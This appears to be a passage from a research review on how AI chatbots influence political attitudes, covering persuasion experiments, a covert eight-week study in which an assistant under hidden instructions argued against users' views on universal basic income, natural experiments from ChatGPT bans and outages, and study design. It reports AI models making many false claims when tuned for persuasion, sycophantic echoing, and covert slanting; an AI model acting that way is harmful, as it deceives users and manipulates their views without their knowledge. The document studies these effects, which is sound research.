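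Because these figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, they overstate the effect of either one alone. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. The effect on voting intentions was similar. Americans who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

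Lin and colleagues found much larger effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 23 points more supportive, on a 100-point scale, than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. The two groups also moved 9 points apart on legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis hardly changed. Most people had probably thought less about psychedelics than about cannabis or Donald Trump, which would have made it easier for a chatbot to influence their views.

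*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports the largest set of experiments, which covered 707 political issues, 19 AI models and 76,977 British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people's agreement with a policy by about 9 points out of 100, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

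They also tested what makes a model persuasive. Larger models did better, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably about the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The best of eight persuasion strategies was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In the election experiments, when Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

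Many of the models' claims were wrong, however. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% as accurate overall, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, it fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed, but that 30% of its claims would be wrong.

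The errors did not make the models more persuasive, so they seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. These conversations probably produce many people like Anna in the tram example, who learned something true, and some like Ben, who believed something false.

### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

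| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The debaters improved by about a point, which could be due to chance.

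AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). People's sense that the AI had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false.

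One experiment measured a choice instead of a stated opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do with real money, but the sum was small and people chose right after the conversation. Four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

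### How fast the effects fade

More than a month after the American election experiment, about a third of the immediate change in candidate preference seemed to remain. Lin and colleagues based this figure on how much of each person's initial change persisted at follow-up. But people's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and random assignment does not correct for that in this calculation. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups found that 26% of the initial effect remained, which was too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

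The British evidence is firmer. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear. But the effect is small and comes from a single conversation. Many conversations could add up to a large change only if each one added to what remained of the previous one's effect, and these experiments did not test that.

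### Personalisation, party labels and warnings

Experiments have so far found little benefit from personalisation, despite a common fear that assistants will persuade people by exploiting personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding a view, and this added only 0.4 points to the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, removing personalisation made no detectable difference, although the estimate was imprecise. All these tests used information that a model could apply within a short exchange. An assistant that has helped someone for years might have more useful information about them, and the person might trust it more.

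Sycophancy could also matter because of its effect on trust. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted flattering answers more, but these experiments do not show how much years of agreeable conversation would change what someone wants.

An assistant can also change how people feel about each other without changing their opinions on the issues. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American partisans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. When the chatbot agreed with participants, presenting it as a member of the opposing party rather than their own lowered affective polarization by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5. Participants' own positions on the issue did not detectably change. A study that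 measured only policy views would have missed the effect, which had disappeared a month later.

Most people in these experiments could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and in some cases they knew in advance. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), confirms this for the election experiments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about half (48%, 95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

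This suggests that the same argument could be more persuasive in a covert campaign than in an open one, because the targets don't know to be on guard. But a covert campaign has to keep its arguments inconspicuous, which may make them weaker.

### Influence without an argument

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In experiments with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave people an AI writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. People's own attitudes moved towards that side after they wrote with it. Most did not notice the slant, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift. In another experiment, 1,912 people read AI-written summaries of historical events, and the slant of the summaries influenced the opinions they gave afterwards.

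Warnings may work better against a chatbot that argues than against slanted suggestions, because people can recognise an argument and resist it. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase may come to think of it as their own. Slanted suggestions and summaries also don't require the assistant to raise a topic, since the user has already chosen it. But they can influence a political view only when someone asks for help with something political.

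### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences and past instructions. For the first four weeks, participants completed tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to get used to the assistant and begin to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

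The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant that had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then only once, in a sentence or two. The control group (1,106) used the same assistant without these instructions. The overt group (632) also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. Everyone else talked to a chatbot about autumn instead.

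The researchers chose UBI to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. AI companies might also want to promote it.

Three questions about UBI and a guaranteed income measured attitudes. The table gives the effects in the direction the assistant argued, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row shows how much more strongly people felt that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

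| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude to UBI, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Position on $1,500 a month for every adult, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Sense that the assistant was trying to persuade, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign, whose effect was barely statistically significant in a preregistered one-sided test. The 21-point figure comes from treating a survey question as a yes-or-no ballot and counting neutral answers as votes against, so a real referendum campaign could not expect a shift that large from one conversation per voter.

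Velez and colleagues also asked the first UBI question every week during the treatment. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and showed no sign of growth. This is limited evidence against a gradual build-up, because each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD and many people did not come across UBI until the last three weeks, which left little time for an effect to build.

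The covert campaign also slightly hurt the assistant's reputation. People in the covert group rated it as more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 SD) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). They said they trusted it about as much and did not send detectably fewer messages. But participants were paid to use the assistant, so their message counts are weak evidence of whether ordinary customers would have left.

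### Why the gap was tenfold

The covert assistant had few chances to argue its assigned side. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned UBI in 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even when the assistant mentioned UBI, it sometimes hedged or failed to argue its side. On average, each person had only 1.2 conversations in which it clearly argued that side.

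Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an effect of 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14) for compliers, the people who received an argument because they were in the covert group. The overt conversation was still more than five times as effective, so lack of exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion of those who did receive an argument accounts for a factor of about five.

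The covert arguments were much shorter. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People asking about their household budget may also pay little attention to a passing remark about government policy. In the British experiments, dense, factual argument was what persuaded people, and a covert assistant can't provide much of that without revealing that it is trying to persuade.

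Timing may explain some of the rest. The overt group answered the questions minutes after their conversation, while most of the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. The average covert effect was 0.10 SD among people who'd had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 SD among those who'd had one in the week before it. This suggests the effect faded quickly, but people with recent openings may differ from the rest, since having one depended on how they used the assistant. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 SD would have remained after a month, still four times the covert effect.

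An earlier test on the same platform supports the idea that exposure and attention both matter. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. This moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI, although the instructions were just as secret. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost vanished after nine. The longest-lasting effect was on belief in a scientific consensus that social media is harmful, which was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks after the test among people who had heard the one-sided case. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and the belief was only one of five questions, but the result suggests that a slanted picture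 of the evidence can outlast the attitude change it produces.

More exposure did not seem to make the UBI campaign more effective. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would offer. The third with the most predicted openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change more. The test is inconclusive because even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, and the 95% interval includes an increase of 0.038 SD per standard deviation of predicted exposure, which is larger than the campaign's average effect.

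### How often people talk politics with an assistant

An assistant's opportunities to persuade depend on what its users talk about. On the experimental platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Since UBI is relevant to these more common topics, a campaign on most other political issues would have had fewer opportunities than the one on UBI.

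Commercial assistants show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for American conversations with its assistant, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss one of these topics about once every twelve days.

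Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. Its broad definition included requests for help with official forms and complaints to public agencies. Most people wanted information, a draft or a summary, and only a small minority expressed an opinion. After the Associated Press declared Trump the winner of the 2024 election, Americans did not bring up politics much more often, but when they did, they were more likely to take sides and use emotional language. The conversations come from people who agreed to release them or chose to share them, so the percentages may not apply to private use.

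A small share of conversations can still reach many people when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. The people who raise politics with an assistant are probably those who follow it most closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

### What a determined company could do differently

The UBI experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. It covered a topic on which people's views should be easy to change, and attitudes to abortion or a presidential candidate would probably shift less. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and then encouraged them to talk about economics. Ordinary users might give an assistant fewer chances to persuade them.

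In other ways, the experiment may understate what a company could achieve. The hidden instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. Such training increased persuasion in the earlier British experiments, though by only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, compared with 2.3 for open ones. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the campaign began. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have put them on guard the way Orchinik and Rand's warning did.

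The sample is also unusual. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters and randomised 3,160 of them, or about 0.06%. These participants were more Democratic and more politically active than voters in general. People who ignored the invitation might have responded differently.

A company could have its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, but users and auditors would notice that more easily, as they did when Grok, xAI's chatbot, began raising South African politics in unrelated conversations in May 2025. It could instead slant the assistant's answers across many topics or have it draw on biased sources. Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have a larger effect than their instructions did, while a slant across many topics would give auditors more chances to detect it. People mostly ask an assistant about politics to get information, summaries and drafts, so a company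 that controlled those answers would not have to wait for a chance to mention its cause.

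## Outages, bans and model updates as natural experiments on AI assistants

Researchers have used bans and outages of AI assistants to study programming, share trading and people's dependence on the tools. Apparently none has measured political attitudes before and after a ban or outage. The studies mostly use automatically recorded data, such as changes to code, but they show which events make workable experiments and what can go wrong.

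### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority decided that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. The authority lifted the ban four weeks later. Economists then compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

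Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity did not detectably change, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

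Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which uses a larger sample and finds no overall effect on output. But without ChatGPT, people with newer accounts were more likely to do any productive work on a given day, by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's code in 2023 often contained mistakes that beginners struggled to spot.

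Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite over a longer period. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and novices had gained the most from having ChatGPT.

| | First paper, 2023 | Replacement, 2024 | *Beyond Code*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
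| Main period | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Effect of the ban | Releases down about 50% in one group | No overall change in output | Output down 6.4% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that takes weeks, which is reasonable, especially as those four days came just before Easter. Beginners might also benefit at first from losing a misleading tool and miss its help later. But the longer study also found that Italians reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more after the ban ended. The study's regression compares this period with the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so getting it back can't by itself explain the increase. Publicity about the ban may have attracted new users, or Italian developers may have been diverging from the French and Portuguese for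 some other reason, which would cast doubt on the 6.4% too.

All three estimates measure the loss of convenient access to one product. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy within days, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Rival chatbots kept working, as did GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

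*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has a better comparison group, because it compares Italian and foreign financial analysts who cover the same company. It found that the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban and that forecasts became less accurate. Software for detecting AI-written text also suggested that the Italians were using AI less, so the ban changed behaviour despite the workarounds. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), estimated that the shares of Italian firms most exposed to the technology lost about 9% relative to those of less exposed firms.

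*Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) comes closest to a political result. It found that people reacted mostly negatively to the ban and helped each other get round it. As with Brazil's ban on X, a survey of Italians' trust in government that April would have measured annoyance at the ban as well as any effect of losing the assistant.

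### Outages, trading and dependence

Stock markets record trades to the millisecond, so they suit studies of outages that last only an hour or two. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches, reports a fall of roughly 6% over eight outages between February and August 2023.

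*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Small private investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in price movements accounted for 11% of their variation across the market during outages, compared with 17% at other times.

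Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer", making investors' beliefs more alike. If assistants do the same to political opinion, a study of average attitudes could miss it, because people can become more similar without the average changing. Xiaoxue He had no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or who made which trades, and inferred disagreement from trading patterns. Cheng, Lin and Zhao also couldn't observe investors' beliefs directly. They concluded that ChatGPT makes trading better informed, while Xiaoxue He attributes much of the coordinated selling to overreaction.

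Outages of AI services are also less random than they look. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruptions to Anthropic's Claude have clustered around surges in demand and launches of new models. If dramatic news sends so many people to an assistant that it crashes, the news itself may change attitudes that day. The trading results hold when Xiaoxue He excludes days with company news or major economic announcements, and a political study would need a similar check. Some outages also affect many services at once, as when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many others in November 2025.

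Studies of dependence are more descriptive. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and follow-up interviews to study knowledge workers who went four days without AI language models. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and found frustration, humour and anxiety. People who complain about an outage on Reddit probably depend on the tool more than most users. Neither study tests whether using an assistant had changed people's other preferences or beliefs.

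### Did ChatGPT polarize political comments?

The study most relevant to politics is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative, but both became less hostile.

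They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that members of one party in Congress used more than the other. "Gun violence" counts as liberal, for example, and "illegal immigrants" as conservative. ChatGPT's release moved each side's comments about 0.003 further from zero. Most comments score close to zero, so even this small shift would be enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. A separate toxicity score, which averages 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.002.

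ChatGPT became available to everyone on the forum at once, so Wang and colleagues used the previous year as the comparison. They took the change in comments from autumn 2022 to winter 2022–23 and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. The result is a causal estimate only if, without ChatGPT, comments would have changed by the same amount from autumn to winter in both years.

That is a strong assumption, because autumn 2022 included the midterm elections and autumn 2021 did not. Wang and colleagues tested it by pretending the launch had happened three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found no sign of polarization on those dates. These tests cannot rule out effects of events after the launch, such as the December recommendation that prosecutors charge Donald Trump, or the long January fight over the House speakership. With the date moved back six months, less active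 authors also shifted in the opposite direction, which is worrying because a sound design should find no shift at all.

The way the paper sorts authors creates another problem. It classifies people as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021. That period includes the whole autumn of the comparison year. Some people will have landed in the liberal group partly by chance, because they happened to use more liberal phrases than usual that autumn. Their comments would then drift back to normal in winter. No such drift would occur a year later, because the comments from autumn 2022 played no part in the sorting. In this invented example, ChatGPT has no effect on a group of liberals:

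| | Autumn | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 0 |
| Estimated effect of ChatGPT | | | −0.003 |

The group appears to become more liberal by exactly the amount that Wang and colleagues report. The same error would make conservatives look more conservative. The false shift would begin at the end of November, as a real effect would, and would be largest among people who comment rarely, because an average of few comments varies more by chance. Wang and colleagues do find the effect mainly among less active authors, and it starts immediately, although ChatGPT took weeks to spread. It is unknown how much of the result this error explains, but sorting people only by their comments from June to August 2021 would show it.

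Wang and colleagues explain the pattern among less active authors differently. These authors' comments also became longer and more predictable after the launch, which suggests they were using ChatGPT to write them. Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they answered, as one would expect from a sycophantic model. In exchanges between people on the same side, this echoing would make comments more extreme.

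But the paper's method for identifying AI-assisted comments is unreliable. It uses an older OpenAI detector that gives the average comment in the sample only a 29% probability of being human-written, although three of the four periods studied came before ChatGPT existed. The 30% of comments with the lowest scores are then labeled AI-assisted, and many of those must have been written by people. Some of the echoing may also reflect the topic, since a reply to a post about gun violence is likely to contain the words "gun violence" whatever its author thinks.

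Hostility fell even in comments that the detector classified as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest an equilibrium effect, in which polite AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the forum for everyone. The same pattern would appear if people had calmed down after the midterms.

The study measures comments that a model may have helped to write, so even if ChatGPT caused every change in them, the study would not show that it changed anyone's views. A person who pastes in a chatbot's reply may post something more partisan than they believe. Wang and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that "liberals became more liberal, and conservatives more conservative". In the August 2026 version, they refer instead to what people posted, and state that text alone cannot reveal changes in people's underlying beliefs.

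### Events that researchers could use next

Companies often launch or change assistants for some people before others. The table lists the main kinds of event that researchers could use to study attitudes.

| Event | Comparison group | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in some countries first | Similar countries still waiting | National politics changes attitudes in the meantime |
| Assistant added to an existing app | People who rarely used the app beforehand | Heavy users of the app were already changing differently |
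| New default model or setting | Accounts the company has not yet switched | The company changes other features at the same time |
| Retirement of a model | Users of a model that remains available | People who chose the old model are unusual and may resent losing it |
| Sudden change in behaviour | Users of other assistants, over the same days | The change is brief, and news coverage reaches everyone |

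A launch in several waves gives researchers many comparisons, provided the control countries don't have the assistant yet. Companies may launch later where regulation is stricter, as Google did when it brought its chatbot Bard to the European Union in July 2023, about two months after most other countries. Strict regulation may reflect public attitudes to technology.

Adding an assistant to a popular messaging app reaches people who would never have looked for one, but many of them will ignore it, which makes any average effect smaller. A new default has more influence on people who never change their settings, so researchers would learn little from it about those who switch back. Researchers should study launches and retirements separately, because turning X's algorithm off did not undo the effect of turning it on.

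When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. After that, whether someone still had GPT-4o depended on their willingness to pay as well as the date.

A sudden change to Grok in 2025 illustrates what a study could look like. On 14 May, Grok's replies on X began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The change had a clear direction and a known start, and the replies were public. Researchers could have compared how attitudes to South Africa changed among regular Grok users and among other X users, with attitudes to an unrelated country as a placebo. But the episode lasted only hours, many people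 recognised the replies as a malfunction, and non-users soon read about them in newspapers. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a subtler change that nobody noticed.

The other change affected far more people. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. People who mainly use ChatGPT at weekends therefore probably encountered the update more than people who use it only at work. Researchers could compare how the two groups' attitudes changed over that weekend with how they changed over ordinary weekends. They would have to measure how extreme or confident each person's views became, because a flattering assistant pushes people in different directions. Four days is probably too short to change settled preferences, and any survey after 28 April would also pick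 up reactions to the publicity.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.034 SD, the size that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of covert persuasion. That is small, but Velez and colleagues point out that effects of this size could matter in a close election. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

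where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With d = 0.034, each group needs about 13,600 people.

This assumes that the event affects everyone in the exposed group. In an ordinary survey, most respondents will not have used the assistant, or not for anything political. If the event affects only a share p of the group, the average effect shrinks from d to p × d, and the number of respondents needed grows by a factor of 1 ÷ p².

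| Share affected | Average effect, in SD | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 13,600 |
| 50% | 0.017 | 54,300 |
| 10% | 0.0034 | 1.36 million |
| 1% | 0.00034 | 136 million |

One in ten is a realistic figure, perhaps a generous one. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI to look for political information in the week before the 2024 British election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of respondents to a US survey in May 2026 said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. These people are divided among several assistants, and an event usually affects only one. For comparison, the decade of Gallup polling behind the 3G study covered about 840,000 people.

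Interviewing the same people before and after the event reduces the number needed. If their earlier and later answers correlate at ρ, and researchers adjust for the earlier ones, they need only 1 − ρ² times as many people. With a correlation of 0.8, the 1.36 million falls to about 490,000. If researchers interview different people each time and subtract one group's change from the other's, they need twice the original number, or about 2.7 million, in each group in each survey.

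A larger sample does not reduce the noise from events that affect a whole country. Suppose that a scandal or an economic surprise typically moves average opinion in each country by 0.02 SD between surveys. The difference between two countries would then typically change by about 0.028 SD for reasons unrelated to the assistant, which is about eight times the diluted effect of 0.0034 SD. Even if researchers interviewed every adult in both countries, they could not separate the assistant's effect from these other changes. They would need to compare many countries, or groups within one country.

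The more practical solution is to survey people whom the event probably affected. If researchers could identify regular users who often ask an assistant about politics, they might need closer to 13,600 people per group than 1.36 million. They would have to select these users based on how they used the assistant before the event, because people who turn to an assistant during a crisis may differ from those who don't.

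### The data that would make such studies possible

AI companies know who used their assistants and what the assistants answered, but usually not how those people vote. Survey firms often know how people vote, but usually not what they discussed with an assistant. Researchers could ask members of a survey panel for permission to link their survey answers to their conversation records, with names removed. People who agree may be unusual, which limits how far the results apply to others. Comparisons among them would still be fair if the outage, ban or update was unrelated to who they were.

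Existing datasets each have part of what a natural experiment on AI assistants needs. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tracked the web browsing of 2,041 American households that started using AI language models at different times. Their use of search engines eventually fell by more than 20%, while their visits to news sites did not change. The data show when someone opened ChatGPT but not what they asked, and the households chose when to start. Zu had the text of conversations and a precisely dated event, the 2024 election result, but no survey of what users thought. The election result also changed what users were thinking about, but it did not change the assistant.

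Software research shows that records of AI use can be linked to records of what people do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combines the public work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their use of AI tools. Successive generations of tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. The effect on activity close to the tool can therefore overstate the effect on final results. Similarly, an AI assistant's effect on political conversations may overstate its effect on votes.

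Researchers also need to know exactly when a model changed, for whom and in what way. Companies sometimes adjust models and system prompts without announcing it, so the period used for comparison may include an unannounced change. A useful public log would give the hour of each change, the countries it covered and the share of users who received it.

Such a log would not show how the answers changed, and once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it. Researchers could instead ask every major assistant the same few hundred political questions each day, repeat them under different user profiles, and save the answers. They could then predict, before looking at any survey, which attitudes an update should change and in which direction. That would guard against searching through dozens of attitudes until one shows an effect.

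The most valuable addition would be random holdout groups. When a company updates its assistant, it could keep a random 1% of users on the old version for several months and invite people from both groups to an independent survey. Exposure would then be random, as in the deactivation experiments.

It should also be easier to keep people in such an experiment than in one that takes the assistant away, because users in the holdout group would still have a working assistant. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into selection problems when it compared software developers' work with and without AI, and suggested shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps higher pay to improve compliance. Some users in a holdout group might still leave for a competitor if the old version was much worse.

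A company could not reasonably hold back an urgent safety fix, and people in the holdout group would still read posts and news articles that others had written with the new version. A holdout also measures only the difference between two versions, so if both push users equally towards the same opinion, the estimated effect will be zero.

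## Setting an upper bound on an assistant's influence

Eight weeks of covert argument about universal basic income (UBI) moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point in the direction the assistant argued, a difference that chance could easily have produced. A company might report this as "no significant effect", even though the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A 3-point shift in that direction fits the result about as well as a 1-point shift the other way.

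To rule out a large influence, we should therefore look at the upper end of the interval, here 3.7 points. With a tenth as many participants, the same 1-point estimate would have been even less statistically significant, but the upper end would have risen to about 9 points. Smaller studies are more likely to find no significant effect, even though they are less able to rule out a large one.

Equivalence tests make this reasoning explicit. Researchers decide the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that in the standard version the 90% interval must lie entirely within the chosen margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

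For the $1,500 payment, the 90% interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.3 points, so the experiment rules out a 5-point effect but not a 2-point effect. On the three-question UBI index, the estimate was 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a 90% interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.064. By that measure, the campaign probably had some effect, almost certainly smaller than 0.1 SD.

Researchers can't use statistics to decide which margin to choose. No feasible study could exclude an effect as small as the 537 votes by which Bush won Florida. A company that wants to pass the test would prefer a generous margin, so someone should set the margin before the data come in.

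### People who never answer

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for missing answers. In the covert experiment, 81% of each group completed the final survey. Velez and colleagues found that the people who answered were similar across the groups in background and earlier views, which is reassuring, but we don't know what the other 19% thought by then.

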